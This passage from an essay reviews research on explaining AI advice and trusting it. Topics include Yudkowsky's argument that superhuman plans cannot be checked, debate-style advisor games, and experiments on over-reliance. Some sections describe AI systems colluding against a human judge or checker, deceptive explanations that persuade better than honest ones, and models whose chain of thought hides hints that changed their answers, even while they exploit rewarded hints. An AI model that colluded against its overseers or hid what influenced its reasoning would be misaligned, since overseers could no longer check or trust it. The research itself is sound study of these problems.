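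The more persuasive result concerns when to stop. Suppose that a successful explanation is worth 100 minutes of the doctor's time and that each attempt takes five. She has no idea how much she and the engineer have in common, so she considers every amount of overlap equally likely. The chance that the next attempt will succeed is then 1/2 at the start, 1/3 after one failure and 1/(n + 2) after n failures. Another attempt is worth making only if

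100 / (n + 2) > 5

She should therefore give up after 18 failures. But if she actually shares 99 of the engineer's 10,000 concepts, there is about an 84 per cent chance that the first 18 attempts will all fail. A listener who was confident that they had common ground would reasonably continue for longer, because a few failures would hardly change her estimate.

Truong and colleagues conclude that people will sometimes have to trust an AI system because explaining its reasoning would take too much effort. They recommend establishing a track record for each kind of task, as people have done with calculators. A doctor can also reject an AI system's advice, and probably should if the system lacks a good record. The paper acknowledges that someone who accepts an answer without understanding it cannot adapt it to a new case or teach it to anyone else.

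### Yudkowsky's claim about superhuman plans

Yudkowsky makes a stronger claim in *AGI Ruin*, an essay he first posted in 2022. He argues that people cannot inspect the output of an AI system more capable than they are and tell whether its consequences will be good. The essay is published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the charity that Karnofsky criticised under its earlier name.

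One reason is that the system considers options people would not think of. Another is that its output takes effect in the real world, which people understand only partly. A plan people could not have devised must also use something they did not know, such as the fact that a certain series of actions leads to the result they want. So they cannot work out from what they already knew everything else the plan will do.

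In Yudkowsky's example, nobody in the thirteenth century could have predicted what an air conditioner does from an accurate drawing of it, because the design relies on facts about heat and pressure that were unknown then. He thinks human minds are complicated and still poorly understood, so a superhuman plan to manipulate people might succeed even if they had read it. In *Dreams of Friendliness* he adds that people once did not know they were made of cells, and that a superintelligence might likewise discover parts of the world for which people have no concepts. A forecast in ordinary terms could then leave out what matters.

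This is a problem for both the forecast view and the explanation view. But people never foresee all the consequences of a plan, whether it is their own or someone else's. A patient who agrees to an operation cannot predict every effect, but she may be justified in agreeing if she has good reason to think that the surgeon is competent and wants her to recover. Yudkowsky is considering systems that nobody has good reason to trust in this way. He points out that a person could not guarantee the effects of a plan made by an equally clever human who was trying to fool them.

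He also claims that people could not check any plan powerful enough to save the world from dangerous AI. His argument does not support a conclusion that strong, because a plan may depend on a fact that people did not know but can confirm once told. Thirteenth-century engineers with a working air conditioner, for example, could have switched it on and felt the cool air. Whether such a test helps depends on how early the important effects appear and whether people can still reverse them.

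### Checking a result without following the reasoning

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Few people could quickly find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633, but anyone can multiply 89 by 97. The person checking does not need to know how someone else found the numbers.

In Yampolskiy's own example of a good explanation, a chess program sacrifices its queen and justifies the move by showing that it forces checkmate in twelve moves. This proves that the move wins, though it does not reveal how the program chose it. If the opponent has three possible replies each time, there are 3^11, or about 177,000, lines of play to check. A person could not realistically check them all, but a simple program that applies the rules of chess could.

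Mathematicians can use Lean, a computer language for writing proofs, to check a proof without understanding the idea behind it. Every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a relatively small program checks that it does. Readers have to trust this program, but not whoever wrote the proof.

AI companies now use this method for research. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from the summer of 2026, presents ten results on long-standing open problems. According to the company's account, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, an internal version of its model Astra found the arguments, people used the model to prepare manuscripts, and the model then wrote each argument in Lean. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs.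 OpenAI said the results without formal proofs could contain errors, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*.

Proofs in ordinary mathematical language are much harder to check. In February 2026, OpenAI tried ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof, and *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) states that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

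A formal proof also makes the system's track record less important. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had tried and failed to solve before announcing the ten results. Readers would need that number to estimate how often the model succeeds, but not to know whether a theorem with a valid proof is true.

However, the checker verifies only the statement written in Lean, which may differ from the one its author intended. With Lean's natural numbers, for instance, 3 − 5 equals 0, because natural numbers cannot be negative. A careless author could therefore prove a theorem about subtraction that does not mean what readers think. People have to understand the definitions and the final statement, even if they skip everything between them.

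The check also does not show whether the result is new or important, why it is true, or whether the model is honest about anything else. It does solve the problem of too many steps for people to follow, because a machine that people have good reason to trust checks them.

### Teaching people the missing concepts

People may be able to learn some of the concepts they lack. DeepMind's program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless found many close correspondences between the program's internal activity and human chess concepts. Yudkowsky, by contrast, considers it very likely that the thoughts of AI systems consist of concepts alien to people.

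A later study looked for what the program knew and people did not. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, compared the lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with inferior ones it had considered. They represented a concept as a list of numbers, v, that picks out a pattern in the network's activity, z. The pattern had to be at least as strong throughout the preferred line as in the inferior one:

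v · z(preferred line, move t) ≥ v · z(inferior line, move t), for every move t

The dot means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. For plans that worked by avoiding something, the researchers reversed the inequality. Many lists satisfy such conditions, so they chose the one whose numbers had the smallest sum, ignoring minus signs, because such a list tends to be mostly zeros.

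They then tested whether another player could learn each concept. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, and kept the concept only if that version improved on new positions. This eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. The researchers also rejected concepts that they could reconstruct just as well from human games as from AlphaZero's.

Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, took part in the final test. Each first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions before attempting new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

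| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 25 to 47 per cent. Their scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere to provoke the opponent into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the opponent's king, which allowed AlphaZero to sacrifice its queen several moves later. Without that weakness, the sacrifice would have lost the game.

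The results are encouraging, but Schut and colleagues describe them as only a proof of concept. The study had four participants and no comparison group that studied unrelated puzzles. The grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves, and the later puzzles may have been easier. Because of the earlier selection, the study also cannot show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn.

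The grandmasters learned from examples, without anyone explaining the concepts in words. Schut and colleagues had trouble describing some of the concepts themselves. This suggests that people can sometimes acquire an AI system's knowledge when nobody can state it. But the scores measured agreement with AlphaZero, so a grandmaster who learned one of its mistakes would also have appeared to improve. This hardly matters in chess, because AlphaZero has proved its strength by winning games, but a doctor who learned to agree with the pneumonia model would have learned to send asthmatic patients home.

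### Setting one adviser against another

A person who cannot assess an explanation alone might do better if an opponent as capable as the explainer attacked it. In *Advisor games*, Christiano proposes this as a test of whether a system's decisions are understandable. By his definition, a person understands why a decision is good if she can use explanations to distinguish it from a bad one without trying both. An image-recognition program would pass the test if it could convince a blind person that its answers were right.

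In the game, two AI advisers each recommend a decision to a human judge, who does not know at first which of them is friendly. The friendly adviser tries to help her get a good result, and the other tries to steer her to a bad one. For example, two medical systems might argue for different diagnoses, cite the past cases they rely on and point out flaws in each other's reasoning. The friendly adviser and the judge succeed if she does well whatever the other adviser does. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a related method, debate, in 2018.

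This can greatly reduce the number of steps a person has to examine. Suppose the advisers disagree about the result of a calculation with a billion steps. The judge asks each for the result halfway through. If they disagree there, the first error is in the first half, and if they agree, it is in the second. She repeats the process on the half that contains the error, and after about 30 rounds only one step remains, because 2^30 is slightly more than a billion. She can check that step herself.

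Christiano acknowledges that this procedure reveals a serious flaw in his proposal. The judge can establish which adviser correctly ran a given program, but not whether to trust the program. In the pneumonia case, she would discover that the model did give the asthmatic man a low risk score, and she might send him home. Christiano suggests several changes to the rules, such as telling the judge nothing about the friendly adviser's program, but he finds none of them fully satisfactory.

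The game also depends on true explanations being more convincing than false ones. If the judge believes the more eloquent adviser, the friendly one will win only if it is at least as eloquent as its opponent. Yampolskiy is surprised that anyone proposes to expose people to competing explanations from AI systems that could exploit human limitations. Yudkowsky objects that sufficiently advanced systems could cooperate with each other against the judge. In his example, a system that designs tiny machines offers the system checking its designs a share of the universe in return for approving them.

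Criticism may still be useful despite these objections. An opponent may notice an omission that the judge would have missed, and the judge can often verify it without relying on either adviser. But *Advisor games* proposes this method without testing it, and Christiano thought at the time that only very simple tasks were feasible.

He also considers decisions that are too fast for a person, such as how a robot should move a joint in a fraction of a second. A simple program would act as arbiter, letting the advisers try to settle their disagreement and calling in the human judge only if they failed. It would record which adviser had given bad advice, so it would rely partly on their track records.

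### Plans that act on the world

Suppose an AI system gives the city in Bostrom's example a plan for ending its traffic jams. The plan changes the timing of 400 traffic lights and the price of every parking space. Officials can read the whole plan, but they can't calculate how all the changes will interact.

Engineers could prove that new traffic-light software will never give crossing streams of traffic a green light at the same time. To prove that it will shorten journeys, they would need a world model of how drivers respond. Chess is different because its rules determine exactly what follows from each move.

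Planners could also study examples of the system's work, as the grandmasters did. If they learned to recognise good timings for a group of lights, they could judge part of the plan themselves. But they would need examples with known results, and few cities have tried similar plans. Learning to predict the system's recommendations would not make planners better at predicting traffic.

Criticism from a second system seems more widely useful. The second system could point out that the plan removes the parking spaces nearest the hospital, which officials can confirm on a map. This partly answers Grace's worry that a preview would leave out the details people care about, because the second system has a reason to find them. But the two systems might instead disagree about how many drivers will switch to buses. If they divided that disagreement into smaller ones, they would eventually reach a claim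 about people's future behaviour, which the officials cannot check in advance.

Officials could try the plan in one district for a month and restore the old timings if it failed. They would not need to understand the plan to run this trial, but it could miss slow effects or effects that appear only when the whole city adopts the plan. Yudkowsky's claim is much harder to answer when a plan is irreversible and its important effects depend on mechanisms that no person understands. Officials who approved such a plan would be relying on the system that made it, even if they had read the plan carefully.

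## Whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad

Most AI advice is simple enough that people can often understand an explanation of it, but understanding the explanation may not help them decide whether to follow the advice. An explanation supports justified trust only if it makes people more likely to follow right advice and less likely to follow wrong advice. Researchers can test this by giving people both right and wrong advice, with and without explanations, and recording which advice they follow.

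| | The person follows it | The person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| The advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

It is not enough to measure how often people end up with the right answer. For yes-or-no questions,

accuracy = P(advice right) × P(follow | right) + P(advice wrong) × P(reject | wrong)

Suppose an AI system is right 75 per cent of the time, and a woman follows its advice 60 per cent of the time, whether it is right or wrong. She will be right in 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 55 per cent of cases. If explanations persuade her to follow its advice 80 per cent of the time, right or wrong, her accuracy rises to 65 per cent, although she is no better at telling good advice from bad. If the system were right only 40 per cent of the time, the same explanations would reduce her accuracy from 48 to 44 per cent.

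*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 people judged the prices of used cars with help from an AI system that was right 75 per cent of the time. Written explanations improved people's decisions, but they seem to have done so by making people follow the system more, not by helping them notice its mistakes.

Some participants also saw the system's conclusions from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone. When the two conclusions agreed, people followed the advice more often, although the researchers had arranged the cases so that agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right. Seeing the two conclusions disagree did not change people's decisions. Giving some weight to agreement between two sources is usually sensible, so the first result is less worrying than the second.

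### Learning from results

An earlier experiment, reported in *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021), compared explanations with feedback on results. It recruited 800 people for one version and 711 for another. Participants read about couples who had met at speed-dating events and estimated how likely each couple was to want a second date. They then saw an AI system's estimate and could revise their own. Some also saw a bar chart of the factors that influenced the system's estimates, either in general or for that couple. Some learned after each revision what the couple had actually done.

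The researchers measured trust by how far people moved towards the system's estimate:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − AI estimate)

Someone who starts at 30 per cent, sees an AI estimate of 70 and moves to 50 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Knowledge at Wharton, published by the business school where some of the researchers worked, illustrates excessive trust with a person who starts at 25 per cent, sees an AI estimate of 50 and moves to 75, a weight of 2.

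Feedback on results clearly increased the weight people gave to advice in both versions. The charts had a smaller effect, which was not reliable. Neither improved accuracy much. People's average error fell by 14.6 per cent when they saw only the AI estimate, by about 16 or 17 per cent with a chart, by 18.5 per cent with feedback, and by up to 22.1 per cent with both. Among people who received no feedback, the charts slightly increased both the share of estimates that improved, from 57 to 59 per cent, and the share that got worse, from 21 to 24 per cent. These differences are small, but they are what one would expect if the charts persuaded people without helping them tell good advice from bad.

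Participants learned how earlier couples had turned out. This gave them a short track record but not a forecast, so they still had to guess what the next couple would do. The experiment therefore gives some support to the reliability view over the explanation view, but it does not test the forecast view. It also shows that people can misuse a track record. After the system had made one of their estimates worse, participants gave it less weight on the next couple, even though the system was still more accurate than they were on average.

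People also respond weakly to a bare statement of accuracy. In an experiment by Yin and colleagues, described by Buijsman, people agreed with a model 81 per cent of the time after reading that it was 95 per cent accurate, and 75 per cent of the time after reading that it was 60 per cent accurate. But even limited information about accuracy may be more useful than some explanations. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. Information about the AI system's accuracy was more helpful than heatmaps for judging when to follow its advice.

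In another hotel-review experiment, from 2023, people gave their own answers before seeing those of a system that was right 86 per cent of the time. Buijsman reports that in the control group they were right 55.5 per cent of the time without the system's help and 53.9 per cent with it. When the system disagreed with them, they kept their own answer 72 per cent of the time.

People's reluctance to switch cannot by itself explain these figures. If the system had been right about 86 per cent of the reviews they saw, and they had switched in a random 28 per cent of disagreements, their accuracy would have risen by about 9 percentage points. Either they switched mostly when they should not have, or the reviews included an unusual number of the system's mistakes. Researchers sometimes include extra mistakes to observe over-reliance. *Dissenting Explanations* (2023) describes a hotel-review experiment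 in which the model was wrong about 8 of 20 reviews, although a similar model had been about 87 per cent accurate on the same task. Such experiments are useful for studying how people handle errors, but they can underestimate how much a system would help in ordinary use.

### Recruiters with a better adviser

A good track record may also make people careless. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) paid 181 professional recruiters to each judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew each applicant's score in a mathematics test. Some recruiters worked alone, and others had an AI system that was right about 75 per cent of the time, 85 per cent of the time or always. Recruiters with a system knew how accurate it was and practised with it first. Those with the 85 per cent system spent less time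 on each application and made less accurate assessments than those with the 75 per cent system.

Dell'Acqua explains this with a mathematical model, which a simplified example can illustrate. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter, and a careful check always gives the right answer but takes effort that reduces this value by 0.2. Checking is then worth 0.8. If the system is right 75 per cent of the time, following it without checking is worth only 0.75, so she checks and is always right. If it is right 85 per cent of the time, following it is worth 0.85, so she stops checking and is wrong in 15 per cent of cases. The better system leads to worse decisions, even though she acts sensibly in both cases.

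The economist Jason Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that Dell'Acqua's result would hold up if someone repeated the experiment. He calculates from Dell'Acqua's results that recruiters were right about 72.3 per cent of the time alone, 75.4 per cent with the weaker system and 74.4 per cent with the better one. The difference between the systems was clearer on a score that included the recruiters' confidence, but it was only just statistically significant. The instructions also described one system as having performed "well" and the other "very well", and this wording might have affected the recruiters more than the systems' accuracy did.

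Dell'Acqua also points out that recruiters with the better system would have been right 85 per cent of the time if they had followed it. He admits that his model simplifies by assuming that effort leads to the right answer, but recruiters who worked alone were wrong more than a quarter of the time. For a narrow task like this, with a well-tested system, it may be better to let the system decide than to make people more attentive.

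### Explanations that persuade

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe et al., 2025) compared different formats of explanation and found that many people hardly read them. The 283 participants looked at records of Portuguese university students, including grades and debts, and predicted which students would drop out. They then saw an AI system's suggestion, which was right in 11 of 15 cases, and made a final choice. One group received no explanation. The others saw which facts had influenced the system, highlighted in the student's record, shown in a bar chart or described in written text.

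To test attention, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling participants to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who received it, 87 per cent missed it. In 45 per cent of all cases, people spent less than five seconds on the system's suggestion and any explanation. They took about half as long when the system agreed with them, so an explanation is unlikely to reveal a mistake that the person and the system share.

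When the system disagreed with them, people switched to its answer this often:

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 48% | 34% |
| Written explanation, no experience of AI | 77% | 73% |
| Written explanation, experience of AI | 51% | 37% |

The first row shows that people had some ability to tell when the system was right. But it includes the group without explanations, so it doesn't show that explanations gave them this ability. When given written explanations, people with no experience of AI switched their answers often but showed almost no ability to tell good advice from bad. This comparison comes from small groups and an unplanned analysis, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

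Perhaps these explanations contained nothing that would reveal a mistake. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, tested explanations that could reveal one. In 2022 they asked 218 people to rate six job applicants from their CVs, with help from an algorithm. The algorithm scored three applicants accurately and the other three 40 per cent too low. Half of the participants also saw a chart of how grades, language skills and other qualifications had affected each score. The charts for the scores that were too low contained visible errors. One showed an applicant's final grade and English lowering the score, although the CV showed an above-average grade and fluent English.

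The researchers intended these errors to help people see that the scores were wrong, but people who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong scores than people who did not. When the scores were accurate, the charts made little difference. People who saw the charts also felt they understood the algorithm better. Inaccurate scores surprised participants, and surprise reduced their trust, but a chart that seemed to explain a low score may have made them doubt their own reading of the CV.

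These results do not depend on whether an explanation accurately describes the model's reasoning, since an accurate account of bad reasoning can also persuade. Explanations can be even more dangerous when they come from a deceptive system. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) found the effect its title describes in an experiment with true and false news headlines.

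Mishra and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments. One found that AI assistance improved people's performance, but that adding explanations to the AI system's answer didn't improve it further. The other covered 106 experiments and found that people and AI systems together did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone. Individual experiments can differ a lot from the average. In one that Mishra and colleagues cite, explanations led people to accept more of the right advice without making them worse at rejecting wrong advice.

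### When an answer is cheap to check

Part of the variation probably comes from how much work people must do to check an answer. Checking is worthwhile if

chance the advice is wrong × loss from following wrong advice > cost of checking

assuming that the check would reveal a mistake. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that an AI system has misread her insurance policy, and a mistake would cost her £100. Checking is worth up to £25 to her. If she would have to spend an hour reading the policy, and she values the hour at £30, she will not check. If the system's explanation directs her to the relevant paragraph, checking might cost her only £2, so she should do it.

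But the explanation might also be so fluent that she thinks the chance of a mistake is only 1 per cent. Checking then seems worth only £1, so she won't bother even though it is cheap. An explanation can therefore make checking easier while making it seem unnecessary. Mishra and colleagues cite research suggesting that people's reliance depends less on receiving an explanation than on being able to verify a claim for themselves.

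This account fits many of the disappointing results. A chart can show that attractiveness affected an estimate about a couple, but nobody can use it to check whether the couple will meet again. *Dissenting Explanations* deliberately uses a task for which explanations would not provide verifiable proof. Knowledge of the subject also makes checking easier. Ahn and colleagues describe an experiment in which none of four kinds of explanation helped people judge when to trust a system on an unfamiliar subject, while two helped slightly on a familiar one. The researchers who read the rule about asthma and pneumonia could draw on medical knowledge that most participants in online experiments do not have.

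In fact-checking, the answer is often easier to verify. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people eight claims, each with an AI system's verdict and how certain it was. One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The system judged this false, and participants could open two documents beside the verdict to see why. One quoted the original source as stating that a windmill on a good site might repay the energy in three years or less.

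The researchers gave one group an explanation of the verdict, a second an explanation of why the system was more or less certain, and a third no real explanation. For each claim, participants could use the system's verdict or decide that it needed more research. They used the verdict this often:

| | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% |
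| No explanation | 73% | 36% |

All three groups were much more likely to use a correct verdict than a wrong one, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. All but three people opened some of the evidence, and 64 per cent opened both documents for every claim. In an earlier experiment that put sources behind links, people opened at least one only 22 to 28 per cent of the time. People may have opened the evidence more often here because it was on the same screen, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

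The results are consistent with the idea that access to evidence matters more than explanation, but they do not prove it. Every group could open the documents, so the results don't show how people would have done without them. People without an explanation also opened more documents, which suggests that the other groups partly relied on explanations instead of the evidence. Evidence can also mislead people. Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources, and some participants treated the presence of statistics as a sign that a document was reliable.

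In another experiment, reported in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers from a language model. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Contradictions are especially easy to spot because the reader needs no outside information.

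Warnings lack the same advantage. The same paper describes a test with 400 people of three ways to reduce over-reliance: a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of words the model was uncertain about, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the test, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance. A warning that makes people doubt all advice equally can stop them from following bad advice, but it can also lead them to reject good advice.

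Hunsicker and colleagues' experiment is harder to fit into this account. Participants could have found the errors in the charts by comparing them with a CV on the same page, yet the charts still led them towards the wrong scores. Perhaps they did not think they needed to check. Making checks easy will help only if people also have a reason to check.

### Evidence for and against each option

Tim Miller, who worked with Jacovi on the definition of trust, thinks many of these problems begin when a system recommends an answer. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he compares two friends with good judgement. Bluster tells you what to do and defends it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it, but never tells you what to choose. Most AI advisers are like Bluster, and Miller would like more of them to be like Prudence, an approach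 he calls evaluative AI.

His example is a tool that highlights the three most plausible of seven diagnoses for a skin lesion. When the doctor asks about one of them, basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool lists the lesion's position, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for it, and its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. The doctor can then ask about the other diagnoses before deciding. An ordinary explanation would mainly give her reasons for the system's own answer.

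Miller bases this partly on research into how experts think. In a study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixed on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. Trainees who quickly formed an idea and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. A tool that supplies such evidence would help people make decisions this way.

Miller acknowledges that people may ignore the evidence just as they ignore explanations, and that weighing it takes more effort. When he asked an audience of over 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster. But people may like the idea of Prudence more than the work involved. In experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, some designs made participants think before they received a recommendation, for instance by requiring them to answer first. These designs slightly reduced over-reliance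 but did not significantly improve performance, and participants liked them least. Miller therefore recommends his approach mainly for important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to consider.

Withholding a recommendation can also lead to worse decisions when the system is better than the person. Given only the evidence for and against each applicant, Dell'Acqua's recruiters would have needed to become much better judges to match the system that was 85 per cent accurate. Miller's approach is more promising when the person has information that the system lacks, as a doctor who has examined the patient often does.

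Miller's paper offers a prototype but no experiment to show whether the approach works. Some related evidence is encouraging. Mishra and colleagues cite a study in which people who gave opinions on separate aspects of a decision and discussed any disagreements with the AI system relied on it more appropriately than people who received conventional explanations. Warren and colleagues also gave people evidence to examine, but always with the system's verdict, so they did not test what happens without one.

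Miller's criteria for good decision support go beyond explanation. He wants tools to help people identify the possible outcomes of each option, judge which are likely and consider how they would affect everyone involved. This is close to the forecast view. But his skin-cancer tool helps only with the diagnosis and would not forecast how the patient is likely to fare if the doctor removes the lesion now or waits a month.

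Few experiments seem to show people the predicted consequences of each option, and none of the experiments on explanations described above did. In Spillner and colleagues' study, participants predicted who would drop out so that the university could offer those students extra help, but nobody asked whether the help would work. Suppose help would lower one student's chance of dropping out from 80 to 75 per cent, and another's from 40 to 15 per cent. A participant who correctly identified the student more likely to drop out would give the help to the first, although it would do far more for the second.

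To compare explanations with forecasts, researchers could show some participants why the system rated the first student at greater risk, show others these four percentages, and record whom they chose to help. Some of the forecasts would have to be wrong, because people might follow wrong forecasts as readily as they follow wrong advice with a good explanation.

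## Whether explanations are true of the model

An explanation can persuade people, or even help them, without describing how the model reached its answer. This hardly matters to someone checking an insurance clause, who only needs to know which paragraph to read. But an engineer looking for hidden errors needs a faithful explanation, and so does an applicant planning how to qualify for a loan. Researchers can't directly compare a language model's explanation with its reasoning, because there is no readable record of that reasoning, so they use indirect tests. Some tests change the question and check whether the explanation mentions the change. Others check whether the explanation helps an observer predict the model's next answers.

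### Planting a hint

Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question in chemistry. Researchers ask again, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C, which is wrong, and the model now answers C. Only the hint has changed, so it presumably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. The score is

faithfulness rate = answers changed by the hint whose reasoning acknowledges it / all answers changed by the hint

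*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports the results of this test, which Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2025 with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a more detailed explanation is not necessarily a truer one. When further training rewarded the models for exploiting hints, they used the hints more but mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the time.

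Young repeated the test on 12 downloadable models with 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not consistently score higher. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, almost twice its score in the Anthropic study. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his definition of acknowledgement was broader, and that DeepSeek may have updated the model. Even at this higher rate, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning left out the hint that had changed its answer in about a quarter of cases.

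The rate also depended on the kind of hint:

| What the hint told the model | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

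The two lowest rates are for hints that resemble what people mention in ordinary conversation, such as what an expert told them or what the model said last week. Someone who mentions such things when asking for advice has particular reason to doubt that the model's reasoning will reveal their effect on its answer.

People who read only the final answer learn even less. In a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young thinks the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it. A simpler explanation is that the models were asked to select an answer, and a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning.

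These percentages also depend on the scoring method, so small differences between studies mean little. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), a companion paper, scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways. A search for telltale words gave a faithfulness rate of 74.4 per cent. Adding a panel of language models to judge the unclear cases raised it to 82.6 per cent. A single stricter judge, which checked whether the reasoning depended on the hint, gave 69.7 per cent. A chain of thought that mentions the professor but presents C as an independent conclusion would pass the word search but fail the stricter judge.

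### Whether leaving out the hint makes reasoning unfaithful

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that the hint test counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Any short account of a model's computation has to leave things out.

The researchers first reproduced the usual result with three small models, whose reasoning failed to mention the hint in at least 80 per cent of cases. They then tested these failures in two other ways. The first test replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning must have contributed to it. The second altered the model's weights so that it unlearned one step of its reasoning at a time, and counted the reasoning as faithful if removing any step changed the answer. For one of the models, Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the failures that the researchers could test this way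 passed.

This shows that the written reasoning often affects the answer. But passing such a test requires only one step to matter, which is a low standard, and the tests can also mislead. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) measured how much two models' answers changed without the written reasoning, where one model was more faithful by a separate criterion. The more faithful model's answers changed less, when a good measure should show them changing more.

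Zaman and Srivastava also had each model answer the same question 128 times, and calculated the chance that at least one of k chains of thought would mention the hint. With the professor hint, this chance rose to nearly 90 per cent at k = 16 for Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. They take the rise as a sign that the reasoning was incomplete rather than unfaithful. However, the chance would rise steeply even if the model seldom mentioned the hint. If each chain of thought had an independent 13 per cent chance of mentioning it, the chance for 16 of them would be

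1 − (1 − 0.13)^16 ≈ 89%

A person asking for advice normally reads one chain of thought, not sixteen. Extra attempts also made little difference for hints hidden in the question's data or formatting.

Their last argument uses causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a hint's effect passes through the written reasoning. Some of the effect passed through reasoning that never mentioned the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to write out the arguments for C and neglect those for B, and the arguments it wrote would then lead it to answer C.

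Zaman and Srivastava are right that such reasoning helps produce the answer rather than just justifying it afterwards. But it may still be useless to the person reading it, because the hint test counts only cases in which the missing detail changed the answer. If an applicant's postcode led a model to look harder for problems with her debts, a chain of thought about her debts would affect the decision but leave out the postcode's influence, which is what she most needed to know.

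### Predicting the model's next answer

Another weakness of the hint test is that it works only when a model falls for the hint, so researchers will have fewer cases to examine as models become harder to mislead. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* quotes Anthropic's admission, in its 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it had no viable dedicated evaluation of whether the model's reasoning was faithful. The paper's own prediction test works even if the model makes no mistakes.

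The researchers tested 18 models, including some from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of questions drawn from seven sets of records on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover. The questions in each pair described two people from the same records, or two dilemmas, that differed in no more than two details. Five other language models predicted the tested model's second answer from its first, once without the tested model's explanation and once with it.

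The improvement in their accuracy is hard to interpret by itself, because an observer who is already right 95 per cent of the time can gain at most 5 points. The researchers therefore divide it by the largest improvement possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, which means they remove a net 30 per cent of the observers' errors. A gain of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations made the observers less accurate.

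The models' gains ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. The average was 42.8 per cent for questions about diabetes but only 6.0 per cent for moral dilemmas. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because a model that gives different answers to the same question can't be predicted perfectly. But for Gemma 3 27B, the researchers calculated that a perfect observer could have achieved a gain of 91.0 per cent, and the actual gain was 34.9. That gap must come from poor explanations or from observers who failed to use good ones.

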